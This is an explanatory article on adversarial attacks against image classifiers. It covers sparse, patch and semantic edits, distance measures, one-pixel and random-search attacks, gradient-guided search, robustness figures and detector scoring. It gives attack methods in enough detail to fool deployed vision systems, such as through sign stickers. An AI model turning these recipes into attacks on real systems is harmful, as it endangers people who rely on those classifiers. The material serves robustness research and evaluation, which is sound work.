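# How image classifiers and edit detectors respond to few-pixel, small-region and semantic changes

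## Images, classifiers and the three kinds of small edit

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "cat", "truck" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers learn from large numbers of labelled examples and work well on ordinary photographs, but they can fail on a picture that someone has altered slightly to fool them. Researchers call such a picture an adversarial example. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's vocabulary from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) date early known attacks of this kind to work by Kearns and Li in 1988 and demonstrations against spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute adversarial examples for neural networks, the kind of model behind most image classifiers.

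A classifier can also fail in the reverse way, still labeling an image "3" after a few pen strokes have turned the 3 into an 8. Because edited pictures mislead people as well as programs, engineers have built separate programs that check pictures for signs of alteration.

### From pixels to scores

A computer stores a colour picture as a grid of pixels, and each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for the amounts of red, green and blue. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 pictures, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as airplane, frog and truck. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes how each picture is stored as 3,072 numbers, with 1,024 red values first, then 1,024 green, then 1,024 blue. Researchers usually divide these values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1. The other standard collection, ImageNet, holds full-sized photographs, which most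 classifiers take in at about 224 by 224 pixels, or roughly 50,000 in total.

The classifier turns these numbers into one score per label, and the label with the highest score is its answer. In a linear classifier, the simplest design, each score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. *Image Classification with Linear Classifiers*, a Stanford lecture by Li, Adeli and colleagues (2026), works through an example with four grey pixels, whose values are 56, 231, 24 and 2. The dog score is 1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9. With other weights, the cat score is −96.8 and the ship score is 60.75 (the slide has 61.95 because it omits the ship's constant of −1.2). A deep neural network stacks many layers of such sums with a non-linear step between them, so its scores do not change in simple proportion to the pixel values.

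The margin is the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. In symbols, for an image x with correct label y and scores f,

$$m(x) = f_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x).$$

If the four-pixel picture shows a dog, the margin is 437.9 − 60.75 = 377.15. A negative margin means the classifier is wrong and an attack has succeeded.

A pixel budget, usually written k, is the largest number of pixels that an attack may change, each to any value. In the same toy picture, the most damaging choice with k = 1 is the fourth pixel. Its weights are 2.0 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.3 for ship, so raising it from 2 to 255 adds 506 to the cat score and leaves the dog score unchanged. The margin drops to 28.7, and the answer is still "dog". With k = 2, the attacker can also set the first pixel to 0, which lowers the dog score by 84 and the cat score by only 11.2. The margin falls to −44.1,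 and the answer becomes "cat".

### Three kinds of edit

A sparse edit changes a few pixels, which may lie anywhere in the image. Stuck pixels in a camera sensor have a similar effect, leaving coloured dots scattered over every photograph. The extreme case is an edit to a single pixel, which *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) made well known.

A patch changes one connected region of an image and can contain anything. The usual example is a sticker on a road sign, and Vassilev and colleagues describe such an attack using black and white stickers. A patch doesn't need to be hidden, because passers-by may see the sticker without finding it suspicious.

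A semantic edit changes how a person would describe the picture, for example by making a red car blue, replacing the beach behind a dog with snow, or altering a word on a shop front. Semantic edits can overlap with patches, since a repainted digit on a price tag changes the description but also fills one small connected region.

Whether an edit changes the correct label depends on the list of labels. Repainting a red car blue leaves the label "car" correct, but if the program has to choose between the captions "a red car" and "a blue car", the correct caption changes. A black stroke that turns a speed limit of 30 into 80 changes the correct label for any program that reads signs, though it may cover less of the picture than a sticker that leaves the limit unchanged.

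So a classifier can make two opposite mistakes. It can change its answer when the correct label has stayed the same, or keep its answer when the correct label has changed. A program that answered "30" to every picture would never make the first mistake, but it would be useless. Any claim that a classifier is "robust" to small edits therefore needs to state which edits should not change its answer.

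### Measuring the size of a change

To compare edits, researchers subtract the original image from the altered one and measure the resulting list of differences. Carlini and Wagner's *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) names three measures in wide use:

- L0 counts how many entries changed, however much each of them changed.
- L2 is the Euclidean length: square every difference, add up the squares, take the root.
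- L∞ ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single value.

Some papers, including *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary $\ell_p$ Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Duhme, Eilers and Jiang, 2026), define L0 as the number of non-zero values, so one colour pixel can add up to three to the count. Work on pixel budgets counts pixels instead. Here L0 always means the number of changed pixels.

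The measures can rank the same two edits in opposite orders. In a CIFAR-10 picture with values from 0 to 1, turning one pixel from black to white changes three values by 1 each, so the length is √(1 + 1 + 1) = √3, about 1.73. Shifting every value in the original picture by 8/255 instead gives a length of 8/255 × √3,072, about 1.74. Studies on CIFAR-10 often use 8/255 as a limit, and a person hardly notices a shift of that size.

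| | One pixel, black to white | Every value shifted by 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed (L0) | 1 | 1,024 |
| Euclidean length (L2) | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| Largest change (L∞) | 1 | 0.031 |
| Sum of all changes (L1) | 3 | 96.4 |

The two edits have almost the same Euclidean length, but the white dot concentrates it in one pixel while the faint overall shift spreads it over 1,024. A defence designed for edits whose largest change is at most 8/255 therefore does not cover the dot, and a defence against one-pixel edits does not cover the shift.

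The last row shows a fourth measure, L1, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) tested whether attacks need to concentrate their changes by fixing the L1 total and capping how far any one value could move. On CIFAR-10 the total was 4, enough to move four of the 3,072 values from 0 to 1. With a cap of 32/255, reaching the same total takes about 32 values. Across 18 combinations of attack, dataset and ordinarily trained model, attacks with caps of 32/255 or lower kept a median of 97% of the uncapped attack's success. Ordinary classifiers are evidently about as vulnerable to a given total change when it is spread out as when it is concentrated. Results varied more for models trained on attacked images, so the finding needs to be checked before it is applied to them.

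None of these numbers measures how much an edit changes an image's meaning. Li and colleagues show a portrait beside three altered copies, one with parts covered, one shifted sideways by a single pixel and one tinted. All three copies are the same pixel distance from the original, even though a person would hardly notice the shift but would certainly see the covered parts. Carlini and Wagner wrote in 2016 that no distance metric matches human perception perfectly, but they used all three metrics because earlier work had.

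### What an attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the model, including its weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit pictures and see the output. Vassilev and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, where the model returns its scores or probabilities, and decision-based attacks, where it returns only the winning label. They call an attack grey-box if the attacker has partial knowledge, such as the model's design but not its weights. But *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) uses "black-box" only for transfer attacks, in which the attacker prepares a picture on one model and hopes that it fools another.

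The practical difference is that a white-box attacker can compute the gradient, a list with one number for every value in the image. Each number gives the rate at which the margin would change if that value alone moved by a tiny amount. The attacker gets the whole list from one backward pass through the network and can then push all 3,072 values in their harmful directions at once. A black-box attacker has to find those directions by trial and error.

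(Many attacks follow the gradient of a loss instead of the margin. A loss is a number that grows as the answer gets worse, and Duhme and colleagues give the usual recipe: make the loss as large as possible while the change stays within a size limit.)

"A tiny amount" matters in that definition because the gradient can mispredict the effect of a large change. In the four-pixel example, brightening the fourth pixel all the way to 255 cuts the dog's margin by 348 points, even though the gradient at the starting point suggests a slight increase. The dog's nearest rival at the start is the ship, so the margin's gradient at that pixel is 0 − (−0.3) = 0.3. As the pixel brightens, the cat overtakes the ship, and the starting gradient doesn't include the cat's score.

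In a deep network the scores also curve as pixels change, which adds to the error. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) shows that when one pixel changes, the true change in the margin can differ from the gradient's prediction by up to λC/2, where C is the number of colour channels (three) and λ measures how fast the gradient itself changes as that pixel varies. The error shrinks with the square of the step, so it is small for a slight change but can reach the full bound when a pixel swings from black to white. In the paper's experiments, partway through a search for harmful pixels, the correlation between predicted and true changes was only 0.10 to 0.28 on nine CIFAR-10 models from a public ranking of robust classifiers, and −0.21 to 0.04 on five ImageNet models. White-box access therefore helps an attacker less when only a few pixels can change than when the whole picture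 can change faintly, though the gradient's sign and its ranking of pixels can still be useful.

The standard summary of such a test is robust accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier still labels correctly after the attack. It depends on the strength of the attack. For one ImageNet model with a budget of 50 pixels, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reports robust accuracy of 40.3% under a search without gradients and 30.5% under a gradient-based attack. Anyone who had run only the weaker attack would have overestimated the model's robust accuracy by nearly ten points. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore always an upper limit. A lower limit requires a certificate, a proof that no change within a stated size can alter the classifier's answer on a given image.

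### Programs that go by the name of detector

An object detector finds the objects in a picture, draws a box around each one and labels it. Vassilev and colleagues note that it is harder to fool than a classifier, because an attacker has to fool it in many boxes of different sizes. An adversarial-input detector decides whether an input was altered to fool a model. A forensic detector decides whether a photograph was generated or edited, and sometimes locates the edit.

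Adversarial-input detectors and forensic detectors are easy to confuse, but they should flag different images. If someone puts a misleading sticker on a real stop sign and photographs it, the adversarial-input detector should flag the photograph, but the forensic detector should not, because nobody edited it. If someone instead erases a bystander from a holiday picture, only the forensic detector should flag it.

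### Scoring a detector

Most detectors of either sort give each image a score, and a person chooses the threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. The detection rate is the share of altered images that set off the alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered or harmlessly processed images that do. Statisticians call these the power and the type I error. *USAD* (2026), which tests an adversarial-input detector on edits of 10 to 100 pixels, uses these terms.

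Suppose a forensic detector scores nine photographs, giving higher scores to more suspicious ones. Four edited photographs get 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five untouched ones get 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector catches three of the four edits (75%) and wrongly flags one of the five untouched photographs (20%). Raising the threshold to 0.75 removes the false alarm, but the detector then catches only two edits (50%). Lowering it to 0.25 catches all four edits but raises the false-alarm rate to 40%. The detector is the same in all three cases, so a detection rate means very little without its false-alarm rate.

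The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and AUC is the area under that curve. AUC is also the chance that a randomly chosen edited image scores higher than a randomly chosen untouched one. The nine photographs make 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the edited picture scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUC is 0.85. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. Because AUC covers every threshold, including ones that no newsroom or court would accept, a detector with a good AUC can still have a poor detection rate at the low false-alarm rates that people need. They need low rates because, when edits are rare, most alarms can otherwise be wrong.

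All of this concerns an image-level verdict, which is one score or one yes-or-no answer for the whole picture. Some forensic detectors also give a pixel-level verdict, a map of the pixels they judge to be altered. The usual score for a map is intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels in both the marked region and the truly edited region, divided by the number in at least one of them. If the edit covers 100 pixels and the detector marks 120, of which 80 are right, the IoU is 80 / (100 + 120 − 80), or about 0.57. Counting correct pixels instead would greatly overrate maps that miss small edits. On a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a blank map that misses the same edit is right about 99.8% of the pixels, but its IoU is zero.

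## Changing a few scattered pixels

An attacker with a pixel budget of k has to decide which pixels to change and what colour to give each of them. Write S for the chosen pixels, v for their new colours and x[S ← v] for the altered picture. The attacker then looks for

$$\min_{|S| \le k,\; v} \; m\big(x[S \leftarrow v]\big),$$

the lowest margin within the budget. The two decisions depend on each other. A pixel that has little effect in one colour may do great damage in another, and its best colour may change once other pixels have changed.

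A CIFAR-10 picture has 1,024 pixels, and each can take 256³ (about 16.8 million) colours, so there are about 1.7 × 10¹⁰ possible one-pixel changes. Many attacks reduce this number by trying only extreme colours, with red, green and blue each at its minimum or maximum. That leaves eight colours per pixel, and trying all of them at every pixel takes 1,024 × 8 = 8,192 evaluations of the classifier. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same count for one pass over a CIFAR-10 picture with two extreme values per channel. For a linear classifier, one of the eight extremes always lowers the margin at least as much as any other colour, but this is not guaranteed for a deep network. Even with only eight colours, trying every option is infeasible when an attack can change many pixels. Choosing 50 pixels of an ImageNet photograph and one of eight colours for each gives more than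 10²¹⁵ combinations.

A related task is to fool a network by changing as few values as possible. Lin, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Adversarial Examples via Sparse Adversarial Attack*, point out that this task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. Practical attacks therefore try only a tiny fraction of the possible changes, and they differ mainly in how they pick the next change and decide whether to keep it.

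### Saliency maps and evolution

Papernot and colleagues published one of the older methods, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), in 2016. The Jacobian is a table of how fast each class score changes with each input value. JSMA uses it to rank the input values by how much they help the attacker's target label, changes the highest-ranked ones, recomputes the table and repeats. This greedy search takes the best-looking change at each step without planning ahead. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, describe JSMA as ranking single elements, so it treats a pixel's red, green and blue values separately. In an example from Su and colleagues, JSMA changed about 4% of the pixels, which a person can easily see.

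The one-pixel attack of Su and colleagues needs no gradient. It uses differential evolution, which improves a population of guesses by combining them. Each guess consists of five numbers: the pixel's column and row, and its new red, green and blue values. The attack starts with 400 guesses, whose positions are spread evenly over the picture and whose colours come from a bell curve around mid-grey. In every generation it makes 400 new guesses, each by taking one old guess and adding half the difference between two others. The paper's formula has a plus sign where standard differential evolution has a minus, presumably a misprint. The attack compares each new guess only with its own predecessor and keeps the one that does more damage. This keeps the population varied, so the guesses don't all converge early on one fairly good pixel.

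The attack makes at most 40,000 new guesses over 100 generations, or about one for every 430,000 possible one-pixel changes. Successful attacks on three CIFAR-10 networks took 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on average. Trying the eight extreme colours at every pixel would have taken fewer evaluations, but it could have missed changes that need an intermediate colour. Such changes may be common, since the successful attacks moved each colour channel by an average of 123 to 145 steps out of a possible 255.

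### One-pixel results from 2017

The one-pixel attack succeeded on 22.6%, 31.4% and 35.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test pictures for three different networks. On ImageNet, Su and colleagues tried 150 photographs against AlexNet, an early deep network that classified only 57.26% of natural test images correctly. The attack succeeded on 16.04% of them, with an average confidence of 22.91% in the wrong label. The ImageNet attack lowered the probability of the correct label without targeting a particular wrong label.

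The paper's best-known figure, the 68.36% in its abstract, is much higher. It is the average for the three networks on a version of CIFAR-10 from Kaggle, a website for data-analysis competitions. Kaggle's version has 300,000 test pictures, some of them rotated, clipped or blurred and some already containing a few random bad pixels. Networks tend to be less confident about such pictures, so a smaller change can alter the answer. Su and colleagues also attacked every picture in their Kaggle sample, including those the network had already misclassified, while on the original set they attacked only correctly classified ones.

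The second difference explains less than half of the gap. The networks misclassified 12% to 15% of the Kaggle pictures, but attacks succeeded 32 to 46 percentage points more often on those pictures than on the original set. The poorer pictures probably explain most of the rest, although the researchers also slightly altered two of the three networks between the experiments.

On the Kaggle pictures, random changes to random pixels succeeded 49.7%, 41.72% and 15.57% of the time for the three networks. Harmful pixels must therefore be common for the first two networks and rarer for the third. It is hard to say how common, because the paper mentions 100 random tries per picture in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. Changing one pixel often changed the label from cat to dog, but hardly ever from cat to automobile. A one-pixel attack mostly succeeds on pictures that already lie close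 to a boundary between two labels.

Morshed, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Review of One-Pixel Attack*, examined 32 studies and found that most still use differential evolution, often on small standard datasets and with inconsistent measures of success. The 2017 figures do not support the review abstract's claim that a single pixel can "reliably induce high-confidence misclassification". At least 64.8% of the correctly classified CIFAR-10 pictures withstood the attack, and where it succeeded, the average confidence in the wrong label was between 54% and 60%.

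Changing more pixels has a much larger effect. Su and colleagues cite an earlier local search that changed 30 to 33 of each picture's 1,024 pixels and made two of the same kinds of network misclassify about 98% of pictures.

### Random search

*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) showed that random search can be an effective attack. The attack starts by giving each of k random pixels one of the eight extreme colours at random. At each step it resets some of the changed pixels to their original colours and gives random extreme colours to the same number of new, randomly chosen pixels. It keeps the swap only if the classifier's margin on the new picture is lower. Early steps swap many pixels at once, and later steps swap fewer.

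Sparse-RS uses only the classifier's scores, yet it beat every white-box method in the comparison. With 50 pixels and at most 10,000 queries, it raised the error rate of an ImageNet ResNet-50 to 95.8%. The best white-box attack with the same pixel budget, PGD₀, reached 81.2%, and a version of JSMA reached 39.6%. With 150 pixels against another ImageNet network, Sparse-RS succeeded on every picture the network had classified correctly, using an average of 171 queries and a median of 25.

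These results seem odd because a white-box attacker has strictly more information. The shape of the search space partly explains them. Suppose an attack may change only one pixel and has changed pixel A, but pixel B would be better. Moving gradually from A to B means passing through images in which both pixels are partly changed, which breaks the one-pixel limit. A random swap can replace A with B in one step. Gradient methods work by small continuous steps, so they need a way around this limit. PGD₀, as Heshmati and colleagues describe it, first finds a harmful change that can touch every pixel and then keeps only the k pixels that changed most. Those k pixels may have little effect without the thousands of others that changed with them.

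Croce and colleagues' version of JSMA also worked better with a rough estimate of the gradient than with the exact one. When it had to estimate the gradient from queries, the error rate it caused on the ResNet-50 rose from 39.6% to 44.8%.

### Where the gradient goes wrong

The previous section gave a limit on how far the gradient can mispredict a one-pixel change. That limit follows from the way the gradient drifts, at a speed of at most λ, as the attack moves the pixel by v. After a fraction t of the move, the gradient is off by at most λt‖v‖. Multiplying by the length of the move and averaging over the way, where t averages one half, bounds the total error:

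$$\Big|\,\text{true change} - \text{predicted change}\,\Big| \;\le\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lambda\,\|v\|^2 .$$

With three channels, ‖v‖² is at most 3, so for a full pixel change the possible error is about as large as the local curvature λ.

Changing each channel from 0 to 1, rather than by 8/255, makes the predicted effect about 32 times larger and the bound on the error about 1,000 times larger. The possible error is therefore about 32 times larger relative to the predicted effect.

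*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tested how well the gradient predicts the effect of changing a single pixel. The experimenters stopped a search partway, ranked the unchanged pixels by how much the gradient predicted each would lower the margin, and then changed them one at a time. On two ImageNet ResNets trained to resist faint changes, the gradient predicted that changing pixels in the top 0.1% would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but changing them raised it by 0.02 to 0.05. The pixels with the steepest gradients were also the ones where the gradient changed fastest. On a CIFAR-10 network, changing the top pixels did lower the margin, but by 0.072 instead of the predicted 0.461.

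Sparse projected gradient descent (sPGD), the strongest earlier white-box attack for a fixed pixel budget, has no protection against such errors because it moves to each new picture whether or not the margin has fallen. It gives every pixel an adjustable weight and changes the k pixels with the largest weights. It alternates between gradient steps on the weights and on the colours, and draws new weights when it stops making progress.

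Since sPGD and Sparse-RS fail on different networks, the usual test combines them. Sparse-AutoAttack runs two versions of sPGD and then Sparse-RS, and counts a picture as broken if any of the three fools the classifier. Sparse-RS, which uses random search, can lag behind the gradient-based sPGD by nearly ten points (40.3% versus 30.5% in the previous section). But on two networks trained specifically against sparse edits, Sparse-RS was the stronger attack, leaving only 35% to 61% of pictures unbroken, while sPGD left 75% to 84%.

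### Keeping a change only if it works

A simplified model shows why the rule for keeping changes matters so much. Suppose a picture has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful to the attacker, and the gradient doesn't indicate which ones. The attack may change 20 pixels and can succeed only if at least 10 of them are helpful.

An attack that accepts every step then amounts to drawing a set of 20 pixels again and again and hoping that one set contains 10 helpful ones. The chance for any one set is at most

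$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 184{,}756 \times 7.7\times 10^{-14} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8},$$

which means at most about one success in 7 × 10⁷ steps.

The attack can instead swap one pixel at a time, still at random, and keep the swap only if the margin falls. This way it doesn't lose the helpful pixels it has found. If the set already holds j helpful pixels, a swap improves it when the removed pixel is unhelpful, with probability (20 − j)/20, and the added pixel is helpful, with probability (50 − j)/1,004. The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find. The tenth takes about 44.5, because fewer helpful pixels remain outside the set and some proposed swaps would remove a helpful one. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps.

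The model assumes that each helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount regardless of the others. Real networks came fairly close to this in a limited test, where the sum of the separate effects of adding one pixel and removing another had a correlation of 0.95 to 1.00 with the effect of doing both. The test doesn't show that twenty changes add up as closely. sPGD also usually gets some information from the gradient, so its real disadvantage is much smaller than a factor of 200,000.

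*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces gradient-guided random search (GRS), an attack that keeps the strict rule and uses the gradient only to suggest swaps.

1. Start with k random pixels in random colours. Run the network forward to get the margin and backward to get the gradient.
2. For every unchanged pixel, find the extreme colour that should lower the margin most, and note the predicted drop. Take a pixel with red 0.2, green 0.9 and blue 0.5, where the margin's gradient is −0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Red should rise to 1 and the other two should fall to 0, for a predicted drop of 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.81.
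3. For every pixel already changed, estimate how much it contributes to lowering the margin at present.
4. Draw some new pixels, favouring large predicted drops, and remove as many old ones, favouring small contributions.
5. Run the network on the result. Keep the swap if the true margin has fallen, and otherwise go back and draw again.

The preferences in step 4 are mild for additions and stronger for removals. A pixel one standard deviation above the average is 1.28 times as likely as an average pixel to be added next, while for removals, the factor is 2.72. Measurements on ImageNet networks motivated this difference. For the four networks trained to resist faint changes, the gradient's ranking of pixels to add had a correlation of only 0.06 to 0.12 with their true effects, compared with 0.63 to 0.65 for its ranking of pixels to remove. The attack also keeps a list of pixels it has recently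 proposed and avoids them until a swap succeeds. Otherwise it would keep proposing the few pixels with the steepest gradients.

When GRS accepted every proposed change, the share of pictures that withstood the attack rose by 11.5 to 29.2 points on CIFAR-10 and by 9.1 to 24.0 points on ImageNet. In an earlier version of the attack, tested on CIFAR-10, using random colours instead of those chosen by the gradient raised that share by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and using random pixels raised it by 0.5 to 1.3. Most of the attack's strength evidently comes from testing each change on the network. The gradient's suggestions still matter for some networks, and on one ImageNet transformer 26.4% of pictures withstood GRS, compared with 40.3% for Sparse-RS.

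The paper compares GRS with sparse-AutoAttack, an ensemble of three attacks, in 18 main settings. GRS was significantly stronger in eight and significantly weaker in one, with no significant difference in the other nine. It needs less than half the computation of a full run of sparse-AutoAttack. GRS processed 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures in 138 to 166 seconds, while the ensemble took 527 to 699 seconds. GRS cannot replace Sparse-RS when an attacker has no access to gradients.

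### How many pixels classifiers withstand in 2026

The table shows recent figures from the same experiments for robust accuracy at each budget, in per cent, after a GRS run of 10,000 steps per picture. Where several networks share a row, it gives the range.

| Network and training | k = 5 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard ResNet-18 | 6.0 | 0.1 | – | – | – |
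| CIFAR-10, five networks trained against L∞ changes | – | – | 3.1–8.5 | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, four networks trained against L2 changes | – | – | 6.4–11.8 | – | – |
| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | – | – | 17.2 | 3.3 | 0.9 |
| ImageNet, three ResNets trained against L∞ changes | – | – | 10.5–20.3 | 4.0–7.7 | 1.3–3.4 |
| ImageNet, XCiT transformer trained against L∞ changes | – | – | 44.6 | 26.4 | 14.5 |

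The standard CIFAR-10 network misclassifies nearly every picture when an attacker can change ten pixels, about 1% of the image. Fooling the standard ImageNet network takes more pixels but a much smaller share of the image. When an attacker can change fifty pixels, or 0.1% of a 224-by-224 photograph, the network classifies only 3.3% of the test pictures correctly.

Training against faint changes to the whole picture gives some protection against few-pixel attacks on CIFAR-10. An earlier version of GRS, which performs about as well on CIFAR-10 as the later one, left 45.2% of pictures unbroken at k = 5 for one L∞-trained network and 59.6% for one L2-trained network. These figures fell to 22.5% and 32.1% at k = 10, and both were at or below 0.5% at k = 30. The L∞-trained network withstood changes to ten pixels about as well as the standard network withstood changes to three (22.5% and 21.8%).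 This training seems to multiply the number of pixels an attacker needs by about three or four, without removing the weakness.

The benefit is less clear on ImageNet. At k = 20, the standard ResNet-50 had a robust accuracy of 17.2%, while two ResNet-50s trained against L∞ changes had 16.9% and 20.3%. This may be partly because robust accuracy counts pictures the network misclassified before the attack as failures, and networks trained to resist attacks usually misclassify more unaltered pictures.

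XCiT, a transformer, stands out with 44.6% at k = 20, and the XCiT network on CIFAR-10 also did best among the five L∞-trained networks. The experiments don't establish whether the design or the training recipe is responsible. Transformers let distant parts of an image interact directly, while the ResNets build up larger regions from small neighbourhoods. But XCiT and the ResNets also come from different research groups with different training recipes, and the experiments include no transformer with standard training.

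All of these figures are upper limits, and repeated attacks lower them, because some pictures that survive one attack have a harmful set of pixels that the search didn't find. Counting a picture as broken if either GRS or sparse-AutoAttack succeeds reduces the share that survive from 6.0% to 5.0% for the standard CIFAR-10 network at k = 5, and from 26.4% to 23.4% for XCiT at k = 50.

Other recent attacks did worse under the same rules, but the rules did not suit all of them. *GreedyPixel* goes through pixels in a fixed order and tries every extreme value at each, and it was designed for changes that can cover the whole picture. When limited to its first 20 pixels, it left 48% to 69% of pictures correctly classified on the nine CIFAR-10 networks with L∞ or L2 training. σ-zero left 19% to 37%. It is designed to minimise the number of changed colour values in each picture rather than to succeed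 within a fixed number of pixels.

### Uneven weights

A small linear classifier shows one reason why changing a few pixels can be enough to change the label. Its input is ten grey pixels, each with the value 0.5, and it chooses between two labels. The margin is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, which is set so that the margin for this image is 2. Moving a pixel to 0 or 1, whichever is worse for the classifier, lowers the margin by half the size of that pixel's weight.

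In one version, all ten weights have size 1. In the other, one weight has size 5.5 and nine have size 0.5. The sizes add up to 10 in both versions.

| | Even weights | Uneven weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest effect of one pixel | 0.5 | 2.75 |
| Pixels needed to make the margin negative | 5 | 1 |
| Equal shift of every pixel needed (L∞) | more than 0.2 | more than 0.2 |
| Euclidean length needed (L2) | more than 0.63 | more than 0.35 |

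The two classifiers are equally robust to a faint shift of the whole picture, because that depends only on the sum of the weights. But changing a single pixel can make the uneven one misclassify the picture. The most that changing k pixels can shift a two-class linear classifier's score is the sum of the k largest single-pixel effects. An attacker can therefore rank the pixels by effect and change the top k, without any search.

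The last row may help explain why L2-trained networks on CIFAR-10 tend to withstand more changed pixels than L∞-trained ones. A single large weight makes a classifier easier to fool with a small L2 change, so L2 training discourages such weights. L∞ training penalises only the total size of the weights, but it can still help against sparse edits by shrinking all the weights relative to the margin. The toy model fits the results only loosely, though, because the networks also differ in size and training data.

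Deep networks respond more strongly to some pixels than to others. In the search on a CIFAR-10 network described above, the top 0.1% of the ranking is a single pixel. Changing it lowered the margin by 0.072 on average, while changing those in the lowest-ranked group raised it by 0.005. The linear picture does not explain why training makes networks respond so unevenly. It also fails on the two ImageNet ResNets where the pixels with the largest apparent weights helped the classifier.

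Lin and colleagues sorted the changes made by very sparse attacks into "obscuring noise", which hides the true class, and "leading noise", which draws the classifier towards the wrong one. The four-pixel dog picture in the previous section contains both. Darkening the first pixel mostly lowers the dog score, and brightening the fourth raises the cat score. In one of their ImageNet examples, changing four colour values made a network label a panda as a mink with 97.9% confidence, even though they had computed the change on a different network. Obscuring noise reduces the margin by lowering its first term, and leading noise reduces it by raising the second. This distinction doesn't explain why so few values can move either term so far.

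### Counting equations and unknowns

Shamir, Safran and colleagues (2019) give a more general argument in *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples*. They found that for a network with m labels, however deep, an attacker must change about m input values to get any chosen label, which is harder than causing just any mistake.

In a simpler case, 20 flat boundaries cut the space of all inputs into more than a million cells. Raising one input moves the picture towards one side or the other of each boundary, so every input has a pattern of 20 plus and minus signs. To reach a chosen cell by changing one input, the attacker needs an input with the right pattern. There are 2²⁰ patterns, so this takes about a million inputs. With two inputs, the attacker can also vary the ratio between the two changes, so each pair covers 40 patterns. About 250 inputs should start to be enough,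 because they form 31,125 pairs. In a test with random boundaries, the pairs covered about 35% of the patterns with 250 inputs, and the share approached 100% as the number of inputs grew.

For a deep network, the argument relies on common networks being piecewise linear, which means that in a small region around any picture, each of the m scores is a weighted sum of the inputs. If the attacker adjusts m inputs, there are m unknowns for m equations, so in general some small adjustment moves all the scores in the desired direction. The picture then enters a region with different weights, and the attacker solves new equations for the same m inputs. The number of changed inputs stays at about m, however many steps this takes and however far the values move. The same reasoning doesn't limit the Euclidean length of the change, because many small steps can add up to a long distance.

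Shamir and colleagues tested few-pixel changes on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with ten labels and 784 grey pixels per image. By changing the same 11 pixels of an image in different ways, they could make a network classify it as any other digit with high confidence.

The argument's main weakness is that it lets pixel values go below 0 and above 255. A real attacker must stay within that range, and may reach its limits long before the scores have moved far enough. The theory therefore does not explain why networks trained differently need quite different numbers of changed pixels to be fooled. The predicted number is also much higher than necessary when there are many labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels, the argument suggests changing about 1,000 values, yet changing 50 pixels, or at most 150 values, defeats a standard network on nearly every photograph. This is consistent with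 the argument because an attacker who accepts any wrong label needs only one of them to score higher than the correct label.

Shamir and colleagues also mention a 2018 theorem by Shafahi and others that covers input values confined to a fixed range. It guarantees that changing enough of these values can produce some wrong answer, but the number of changes the guarantee requires grows with the square root of the number of input values.

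### Following one pixel through the layers

In *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, Vargas and Su (2019) used what they call propagation maps to trace the effect of a one-pixel change through a network. They ran a ResNet on a CIFAR-10 picture before and after the change, subtracted the two sets of internal values at each layer, and kept the largest difference at each position. The maps show where the pixel has an effect at each layer and how strong that effect is.

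In successful attacks, the difference started as a small spot and spread, strongly affecting more than a quarter of the map by the last layer. Some spreading is unavoidable in this design because a layer with 3-by-3 filters passes each value to its immediate neighbours. After 16 such layers, a pixel near the centre of a CIFAR-10 picture can influence every position. Many networks also shrink the image between layers, which speeds up the spread.

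But the maps for failed attacks often look the same. In one failed attack, the pixel's effect faded almost completely before the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack, and the network's confidence in "horse" fell from 99% to 52% without changing the answer. In a third, with a similar map, confidence in "airplane" fell by only one percentage point. The average maps for 318 successful and 682 failed attacks were also hard to tell apart, except that the pixels changed in successful attacks tended to be nearer the centre of the picture. The maps show how a change to one pixel can reach the final scores, but they don't measure what determines whether those scores move far enough in the wrong direction.

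Vargas and Su also tested how much the pixel's exact position matters by applying the colour change from each successful attack to a different pixel.

| Position of the change | LeNet | ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| A random pixel of the same picture | 4.9% | 3.1% |
| One of the eight adjacent pixels | 33.1% | 31.3% |

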